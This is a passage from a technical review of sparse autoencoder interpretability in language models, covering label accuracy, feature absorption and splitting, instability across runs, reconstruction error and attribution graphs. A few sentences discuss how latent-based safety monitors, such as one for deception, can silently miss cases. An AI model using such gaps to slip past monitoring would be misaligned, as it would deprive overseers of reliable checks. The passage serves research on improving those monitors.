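SAE latents are usually easier to label than neurons, but many of their labels also fit only the strongest activations. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and named one latent after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of that work, accepts that very high activations of this latent correspond to the bridge. But it estimates by eye, from a graph of Anthropic's own relevance scores, that such activations make up less than 10% of the total and that the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case.

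A monitor could ignore weak activations, but it might then miss cases it should catch. The critique gives the example of shutting down an AI when a "code error" latent becomes active. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors. One reply to the critique points out that weak activations affect the model's predictions less than strong ones, so they should count for less when researchers score a label. That seems reasonable for judging how well a label fits on average, but weak activations still have some effect, which the label doesn't explain.

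Measurements over whole dictionaries suggest that labels are moderately good. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, generated a label for every latent in two 32,768-latent dictionaries and scored each label by how well it separated 100 texts that activate the latent from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, where guessing should give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

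A label can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a latent without describing what the latent does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of Google's Gemma 2 models to find the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most. For about a quarter of the latents, these tokens had a clear common theme, as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" do. That share depends on their thresholds, but the test does pick out latents with predictable effects. In 88% to 100% of pairs in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a latent with a theme changed the score of its main token more than switching off a comparable latent without one. Latents that fail the test may still do something specific, such as directing attention in the next layer, but a label taken from input texts won't show it.

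### Latents that split

The labels also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of a small model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three with narrower roles, a pattern called *feature splitting*.

Splitting does little harm if each new latent has an accurate, narrower label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the letter L in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one responding to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other to tokens that start with a capital. Someone who found only one and labelled it "starts with L" would overestimate its recall. To detect such cases, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the single best latent for a letter, then on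 the best two, and checked whether adding the second made it clearly more accurate.

A larger dictionary can split a latent even when the model itself doesn't make the finer distinction. In a 2025 experiment by Makelov and others, described by Shi and colleagues, the data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. Yet a randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two, over most of the range of settings they tried. The same researchers found that an SAE for GPT-2 small spread a single fact about IOI prompts, the order of the names, over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Such latents may have no good English label, even though the property they jointly represent is simple.

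### How a latent stops responding to one word

In *feature absorption*, a latent with a general label stops responding to some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent responds to them instead. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to keep few latents active. Shi and colleagues work out a simplified version that shows the mechanism.

Let $w_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ its direction for the word "short", at right angles and both of length 1. The activation is $w_1$ on most words that start with S, $w_1 + w_2$ on "short", and zero on other words. An SAE has two latents,

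$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1^\top h - \delta\, w_2^\top h), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2^\top h),$$

and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 (w_2 + \delta w_1),$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.

At $\delta = 0$, both latents match their labels, and "short" activates both with strength 1. At $\delta = 1$, the first latent is still active on every other S-word but not on "short". The second latent now adds $w_1 + w_2$ by itself, so it supplies the information that "short" starts with S. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1. Since training penalises total activation, it favours $\delta = 1$. Many SAEs fix the length of each latent's output direction at 1. The total then falls only to 1.41, but training still favours $\delta = 1$.

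Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a small SAE on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one but still recovered the two unrelated features. The four directions did not overlap, so absorption does not require superposition. The error is in the SAE's description of the features, since the model stores them cleanly.

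### Absorption in a real language model

The same thing happens with actual words. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 in a dictionary of about 16,000 seems to detect words that start with S. It classifies S-words with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it does not respond to the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

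Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 had taken over the first-letter information. They compared it with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, which gives a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 is about a fifth as aligned with this direction as latent 6510, but it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically is on S-words, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information. When they switched latent 1085 off, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed only the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, switching the latent off had little effect.

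They then measured how common this is using an *absorption rate*, the share of words that the probe classifies correctly even though no first-letter latent activates and a single other latent clearly supplies the letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Average rates reached about 35% in some SAEs, and were higher in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token.

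Chanin and colleagues think these rates are underestimates, because their measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent is only weakened. But they set the measure's thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has reported how often it gives a false positive. All the rates come from first-letter spelling, so they may be quite different for other properties.

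Some evidence suggests that similar combinations occur elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues cite a study in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of a first one, broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So a latent with a very specific label can also carry general information that the label leaves out.

### Exceptions that a clean label hides

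Absorption is hard to notice because analysts usually judge a label by inputs that activate the latent. Suppose that one token in 20 starts with S, and that a latent responds to 65% of these tokens and to nothing else. Every activating example fits the label "starts with S", so reading more of them would not reveal the problem. The label also correctly predicts whether the latent is active on 98% of all tokens. But anyone who used the latent to find tokens that start with S would miss 35% of them.

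The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the missing cases either, because absorption leaves the reconstruction intact. The latent that activates instead is an ordinary member of the dictionary with an accurate label, such as "the word 'short'", and that label doesn't suggest a connection to those cases.

For safety, the concern is that a latent labelled "deception" may not activate on some form of deception because a narrower latent covers it. Nobody has shown this for deception, but Chanin and colleagues raise the worry about monitoring for bias and deceptive behaviour, and training creates the same incentive for any pair of properties where one implies the other. A user can check for such a gap by collecting inputs that fit the label, without regard to the latent, and counting how many activate it. A very easy version, suggested by the critique of the Golden Gate Bridge label, is to search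 a large body of text for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and see how often the latent activates.

Absorption may also be visible in the SAE's weights. In the two-latent example at $\delta = 1$, the first latent's encoder points along $w_1 - w_2$, but its decoder points along $w_1$. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such mismatches, though they note that a mismatch can have other causes.

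### What changes when the dictionary is retrained

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a different random start can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by both the direction it reads and the direction it writes, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

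Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and a more stable type of SAE.

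Many of the latents that appeared in only one SAE had worse labels, but some had very good ones. One latent, with a label score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no close match in the second SAE. So the model may represent a property even if a dictionary has no latent for it. Another training run might have found that property.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that this instability is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears across runs. About 52% were *stable*, meaning a similar latent appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were *unstable*, with a similar latent in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones (on 0.18%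 of tokens, compared with 0.44%) and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Switching off unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable latents differ from run to run, but together they span similar directions. A set of directions that summarises the unstable latents of one SAE summarises those of another almost as well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features lay in the same plane. Because any two directions in a plane can describe every point in it, different runs found different directions, and each of the 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 80 other features, which did not share a plane, reappeared almost every time.

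This is good evidence that the instability is not just noise, but it is of limited help in labeling features. The unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively span about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than a plane, and knowing that a feature lies somewhere in that space does not tell an analyst which inputs activate it. The finding that unstable latents matter little is also based on an average over ordinary text, so it may not hold on unusual inputs.

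Stability across runs does reveal one failure that label scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the latents still got labels with high scores, but very few of them reappeared across runs.

### Rare features and the size of the dictionary

A dictionary with a limited number of latents can reduce its average reconstruction error most by covering common features, since a latent for a rare feature helps on only a few inputs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, with only a few present in any one input. They prove that, under conditions on the data and on the number of active latents, a good dictionary recovers the most common features first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones.

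If this is right, the latents of a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

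The critique of Anthropic's work had found much less continuity. Its author compared lists of safety-related latents from dictionaries of 1 million and 34 million latents, and found counterparts in the larger dictionary for only 7 of the 22 from the smaller one. According to another reply, those lists were probably incomplete, so some of the other 15 may well have had counterparts too. The comparison also involved much rarer features, for which the theory predicts more gaps.

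Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but even with 34 million latents, Anthropic found ones for only about 60% of them. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, then reaching features that are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many latents. Covering everything a large model knows could therefore take an extremely large amount of compute.

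Changing the training data takes fewer resources when the property of interest is known. One reply to the critique describes an SAE that was trained only on chess data and whose latents were all about chess. An SAE trained on many examples of a rare behaviour should likewise be more likely to have latents for it, but this doesn't help with behaviours nobody has thought of.

Peng and colleagues also dispute that larger dictionaries inevitably lose their general latents. Across three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and biological species), they found that the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered every level best. In some cases a general latent disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption gets worse with dictionary size.

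The results may differ partly because the training objectives differ. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, the dictionary can use as many latents on an input as there are features present, and training doesn't reward using fewer, so absorption has no advantage. The penalty in the two-latent example rewards every reduction in activation. The two studies also used different kinds of model. Chanin and colleagues compared public dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so their trend might reverse in larger ones.

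### Remedies

Adjusting the size or sparsity of a standard SAE does not remove absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found at every setting they tried. Dictionaries with too few latents have the opposite problem, in which one latent merges several properties that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues call this *hedging*.

*Nested dictionaries*, also called Matryoshka SAEs, are designed to avoid both. During training, the first few latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. When the first group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, its reconstruction gets worse if the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", which should discourage absorption. Shi and colleagues caution that the nesting imposes a hierarchy, so finding one in the dictionary is not evidence that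 the model uses it.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related method, HierarchicalTopK, which applies the nesting to the latents active on a token instead of to the dictionary. They compared it with three standard designs on the same layer of GPT-2. The ReLU design penalises total activation, TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
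|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Nesting cuts the unstable share by more than two thirds but makes reconstruction slightly worse. The older ReLU design is the most stable by far but reconstructs the activations worst. More training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. For TopK, it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

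They had more success with pooling. They collected the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. However, further training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. None of these comparisons tested whether the labels fit better on weak activations or had fewer silent exceptions, and a latent could have the same gap in every run and still count as stable.

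When an analyst already knows which property to look for, a linear probe is often the better tool. Chanin and colleagues tested how well SAE latents detect first letters, and none matched a probe. Nothing in a probe's training favors leaving out the word "short", either. But a probe needs labelled examples, and it can learn a shortcut that works only on inputs like those examples. An SAE can also help find properties that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do.

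## The part of the activations that features leave unexplained

Even if every latent in an SAE had an accurate label, the labels would describe only the part of the activation that the SAE rebuilds. Researchers usually report the size of the rest as the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2} .$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\hat a$ is its reconstruction, and $\bar a$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the mean has an FVU of 1. Many papers give the "variance explained" instead, which is one minus the FVU.

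The FVU averages the error over tokens and sums it over directions, so it doesn't show which tokens or directions the error falls on. An SAE with an FVU of 1% might make a small error on every token, or it might reconstruct 99 tokens in 100 perfectly and return the mean activation for the other one.

The FVU also doesn't depend on how the model uses the activation. The invented model answers "yes" when $u + 20v$ is positive. An error of 20 in $u$ and an error of 1 in $v$ change this sum by the same amount, but the error in $u$ adds 400 times as much to the FVU.

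### Which tokens have large errors

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text. They fitted a linear formula to predict the squared size of the SAE's reconstruction error from the activation. For most of the SAEs, the formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in error size on held-out tokens. Activation size and the number of active latents were much worse predictors. So was token identity, except in the first few layers, where it was the best predictor. So in most layers, how hard a token is to reconstruct depends largely on its context.

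Larger SAEs have lower average error than smaller ones, but they mostly fail on the same contexts. For pairs of SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and his co-authors predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's by a single constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the two SAEs differed more in size.

Rarity explains part of why some inputs are harder to reconstruct. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 SAE, tested on single tokens without context, reconstructed rarer tokens less accurately, presumably because its training had included fewer examples of them.

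How well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains an activation can also depend on the activation's size. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with one that chooses its latents by the activation's direction and not its length. The two explained about the same share of the variance overall. But on the quarter of tokens with the largest activations, the standard SAE's error was larger than the variance within that group, so always guessing the group's mean would have been more accurate.

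An example in which each activation is a single number shows how this is possible. Suppose a quarter of the activations are near 100 and typically differ from their group's mean by 1, while the rest are near 0. An SAE is off by 5 on each of the large ones and exact on the others. Its average squared error is 6.25, and the total variance is about 1,875, so it explains 99.7% of the variance. But within the large group, its squared error is 25 times the variance, so it badly misrepresents how those activations differ from one another. The overall figure is high because most of the total variance comes from the gap between the two groups, which the SAE reproduces well.

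### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues also asked what the error consists of. They looked for the matrix $B$ for which $Ba$ best predicts the error (with a constant term, omitted here), and used it to divide the error into two parts:

$$a - \hat a = \underbrace{Ba}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(a - \hat a - Ba)}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

Suppose the model stores a feature along a direction $w$ of length 1, at right angles to its other features. If the dictionary has no latent for that feature, the error contains $(w^\top a)\,w$, which is a linear function of the activation $a$.

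A latent with a threshold can produce nonlinear error. Suppose a latent activates only when its feature's strength is above 1. Strengths of 0, 0.5 and 3 then leave errors of 0, 0.5 and 0, and no linear function of strength fits all three errors.

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and often for about half. Shrinkage alone does not explain it, although the SAEs' reconstructions for Gemma 2 were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

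As dictionaries for the middle layers grew, with the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. Only the linear error shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that features absent from the small dictionaries had been part of the linear error. When they extended the trend to much larger dictionaries, some linear error was still left. This gives them three components:

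- absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn;
- linear error that would remain at any size;
- nonlinear error, which would also remain.

The division between absent features and lasting linear error depends on this extrapolation. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ, the researchers took an existing SAE whose two parts were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and labels for the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher. These differences are in the expected direction but modest. The nonlinear part isn't pure noise, since an SAE could still reconstruct about two fifths of its variance.

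Engels and colleagues kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for a good combination of latents for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so simple threshold errors are probably not the main source of the nonlinear part. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using data whose true features were known. When a dictionary contained the wrong directions, searching for a better combination of them for each input could not compensate.

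Some of the nonlinear error may come from features that do not lie along a straight line. Shi and colleagues mention a model that represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. They point out that more latents can approximate a curve more closely, so curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent error. They also warn that "dark matter", a popular name for the unexplained part, refers to different quantities in different papers. It means the FVU in some and the share of influence that passes through error nodes in a graph in others, so the percentages are not comparable.

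### How much the error matters to the output

Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions, at least on average. Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, which raised the prediction loss, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each recovered a share of the lost performance roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more.

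An early experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities two to four and a half times as much, measured by KL divergence, as moving the activation equally far in a random direction. If SAE errors were random noise, the two changes should have had similar effects.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that most of this gap came from using random directions as the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and purely random directions don't reflect this. An earlier correction moved each activation towards another one, but this partly erased the original activation, which is especially disruptive. Lee and Heimersheim instead changed each activation using the difference between two others,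 which were either real or artificial with matching statistics. These changes were generally about as harmful as SAE errors of the same size. The match was close in layer 6, but results varied considerably between layers.

So SAE errors are probably not exceptionally harmful on average, but they are about as disruptive as adding a random mixture of things the model represents. This correction also relies on averages over about two million tokens, which Lee and Heimersheim warn may oversimplify. In the early experiment, many reconstructions did no more damage than a random change of the same size, while many others did far more. Tokens with the most excess damage in one layer tended to have it in other layers too, but a token's frequency made no difference. This is compatible with the finding that rare tokens have larger errors, because the early experiment compared changes of equal size.

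Replacing activations with reconstructions can even improve the model's predictions, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports for one SAE. The study split the reconstruction error into a part along the prediction gradient (the direction in which a small change affects the prediction most) and a part perpendicular to it. Adding back the part along the gradient lowered the loss by a further 0.111, so omitting that part had hurt predictions and the improvement came from omitting the perpendicular part. An improvement is still a mismatch between the explanation and the model, as when a circuit gives the right name where GPT-2 gives the wrong one.

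The FVU on a single prompt is also a poor guide to whether the features explain the model's behaviour on that prompt. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the measured effects of features predict what happens when the features are combined, using six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B. Across three tasks, including IOI, the rank correlation between a prompt's FVU and two measures of prediction failure was between −0.11 and 0.03. A measure based on the features' effects had correlations of 0.20 to 0.43.

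### One direction that accounts for most of the variance

In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. These *massive activations* often occur at the first token, and later tokens attend to them. They can make activations vary far more along one direction than along all the others together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that this makes the FVU look much better than it should.

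Let $w_1$ be the share of the variance along the dominant direction, and call everything outside that direction the *content*. The error has a component along the dominant direction and a component at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

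SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1} .$$

In the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so the content makes up only 0.112% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, for a reported score of 99.96%, but this means they missed 33% of the content (0.037/0.112). The factor $1/(1-w_1)$ is about 893, close to the measured ratio of 891.5. An SAE that copied the dominant direction and returned the mean for everything else would explain 99.89% of the variance.

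| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when reconstructions replace the real activations. The Gemma SAEs miss less of the content than the Qwen ones, and inserting their reconstructions raises the loss less, even though their total FVU is 180 times higher.

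Delisle and Tan's remedy, *bypass*, subtracts the dominant component before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the content FVU from 33.0% to 21.8% and reduced the increase in loss by 44%. The standard SAE could use 64 latents per token, but on tokens with massive activations about 63 of those were partly aligned with the dominant direction, leaving almost none for the content. These tokens are under 2% of the total, but their average squared error outside the dominant direction was 18 times that of ordinary tokens, so they accounted for about a quarter of the content error. Bypass reduced their error by 88%.

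In GPT-2, by contrast, tokens with massive activations had a smaller content error than ordinary tokens, and most of the gain from bypass came from the ordinary tokens. An analyst therefore can't assume that the largest activations are always the worst reconstructed.

Bypass also made the latents with the largest effects on the model much more reproducible between training runs, but it did not do this for the dictionary as a whole. It has other limits:

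- In the other eight models tested, it lowered the content FVU by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its value. With bypass, SAEs still missed between 11% and 28% of the content, depending on the model.
- It requires training a new SAE. For an existing one, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving the aligned latents out of importance rankings, which does not change the reconstruction at all.
- Bypass copies the dominant component directly from the activation. The reconstruction is then exact in that direction, but no latent explains what the component means.

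The confound does not affect every published SAE. The content FVU was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU for Google's first Gemma Scope collection, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so their results are probably not an artefact of one dominant direction. The content FVU was typically about twice the total for the newer Gemma Scope 2, and it was about 99 times the total for Qwen Scope. Removing the most extreme 0.8% of activations, roughly as Qwen Scope's developers did in training, reduced the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03, so the same dictionary can get very different scores depending on how the evaluator treats a few tokens.

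### Text unlike the SAE's training data

An SAE's error also depends on the kind of text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen2.5 7B on educational web pages and tested it on text from other domains. They ran the same tests on a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. For each domain, they then trained a small add-on SAE with 1,024 latents to reconstruct what the original SAE had missed. The table shows the variance explained.

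| Text | Qwen SAE | Qwen with add-on | Llama SAE | Llama with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 67.2% | 67.1–67.6% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |

The Qwen SAE leaves 28% of the variance unexplained on general text and 55% on Russian. The Llama SAE does almost as well on Russian as on general text, so a domain that is hard for one SAE may not be hard for another. Each add-on barely changed the results on general text but made a large difference in chemistry, even though it typically activated only about five extra latents per token in its own domain. The original dictionary evidently lacked some directions that are common in the domain.

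Retraining the whole SAE on one domain can make it worse on other text. When Koriagin and colleagues continued training the Qwen SAE on UN debates alone, the variance it explained rose to 85.0% on the debates but fell from 71.9% to 51.5% on general text.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than general SAEs, and a linear function of the activation predicted less of the remaining error. This fits the view of Engels and colleagues that features missing from the dictionary produce linearly predictable error, since a dictionary with more medical latents should leave less of that error on medical text.

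Domain-specific SAEs still leave some nonlinear error unexplained, so O'Neill and colleagues go too far in concluding that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. About 94% of their examples come from one set of entrance-exam questions, and they put all the examples into a uniform format, so the gains may be smaller on hospital notes or patients' messages.

The domains that matter more for safety may be ones that nobody included in training. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study of how chat models refuse requests, in which SAEs captured features for refusal when trained on chat data but not when trained on the kind of text used for pretraining. As with the SAE trained on chess, training on a specific domain works only if researchers know what to look for and have suitable data.

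One way to avoid choosing the text by hand is to let the model write it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only the start-of-text marker and trained SAEs on the text the models generated. These SAEs performed more consistently across several datasets than SAEs trained on web pages. But text that a model writes without a prompt also has gaps. In about 121 million tokens from Gemma 2B, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token. A behaviour that occurs only in response to an unusual request would probably be missing too.

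Low error on new text would not show that an SAE's latents are reliable there either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a study of image models, points out that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its latents behave outside the training distribution. Even on familiar images, a linear classifier recognised objects from the original activations almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE latents scored 0.897 for one design and 0.752 for another. The comparison is not quite fair because the classifier had more help from labelled examples, but SAE latents had also done worse than probes at detecting first letters.

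An unusually large reconstruction error can still be a warning on a new input, but in models with a dominant direction, the analyst has to remove that direction before measuring the error. If the content FVU of the Qwen SAEs doubled from 33% to 66% on an unfamiliar kind of text and the variances stayed the same, the total variance explained would fall only from 99.96% to 99.93%.

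## Tracing the computation on one prompt at a time

Even a perfect SAE would show only which features are present at one place in a model, not how they lead to other features and eventually to an answer. An *attribution graph* maps these influences on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Because a graph isn't averaged over examples, it can't merge mechanisms that differ between prompts, but it's unclear how much of the graph applies to any other prompt.

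### Building the graph

The method starts with a *transcoder*. Like an SAE, it uses a dictionary of latents, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It can therefore stand in for the block, with labelled latents in place of polysemantic neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and at every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents' activations and the predicted output of the block are

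$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero.

Substituting these predictions for every feed-forward block gives a *replacement model*. The best replacement model for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents and gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes very easy tokens. Errors compound because those in early layers change the input to later layers.

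To study one prompt more closely, the researchers build a *local replacement model*:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the factors by which it rescales its activations.
2. They hold both fixed at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, they add an *error node*, which is the difference $y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}$ between the block's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

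With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each latent is simply a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect on the target of each unit of that activation. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so an analyst who traces an influence back to one can go no further.

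### Why the match is exact, and only on that prompt

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model exactly reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits, because the transcoder's prediction plus the error node always equals the real output. This match is not evidence that the latents explain anything, since a transcoder that always predicted zero would also produce it, with the error nodes containing the entire output of every block.

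Suppose a block turns a number $x$ into $x^2$, and its transcoder predicts $2x$. For $x = 3$, the prediction is 6 and the error node is 3, so the total is 9, which matches the block's output. If we keep the same error node and change the input to 4, the total is $8 + 3 = 11$, but the block's output is 16. A new graph for $x = 4$ would have an error node of 8 and would again be exact, but we'd have to run the model on 4 to build it. We'd also have to run the model on each new prompt to get its attention patterns, which may be completely different.

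Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing activations in the original model. Across pairs of latents, the first latent's influence on the second, as estimated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

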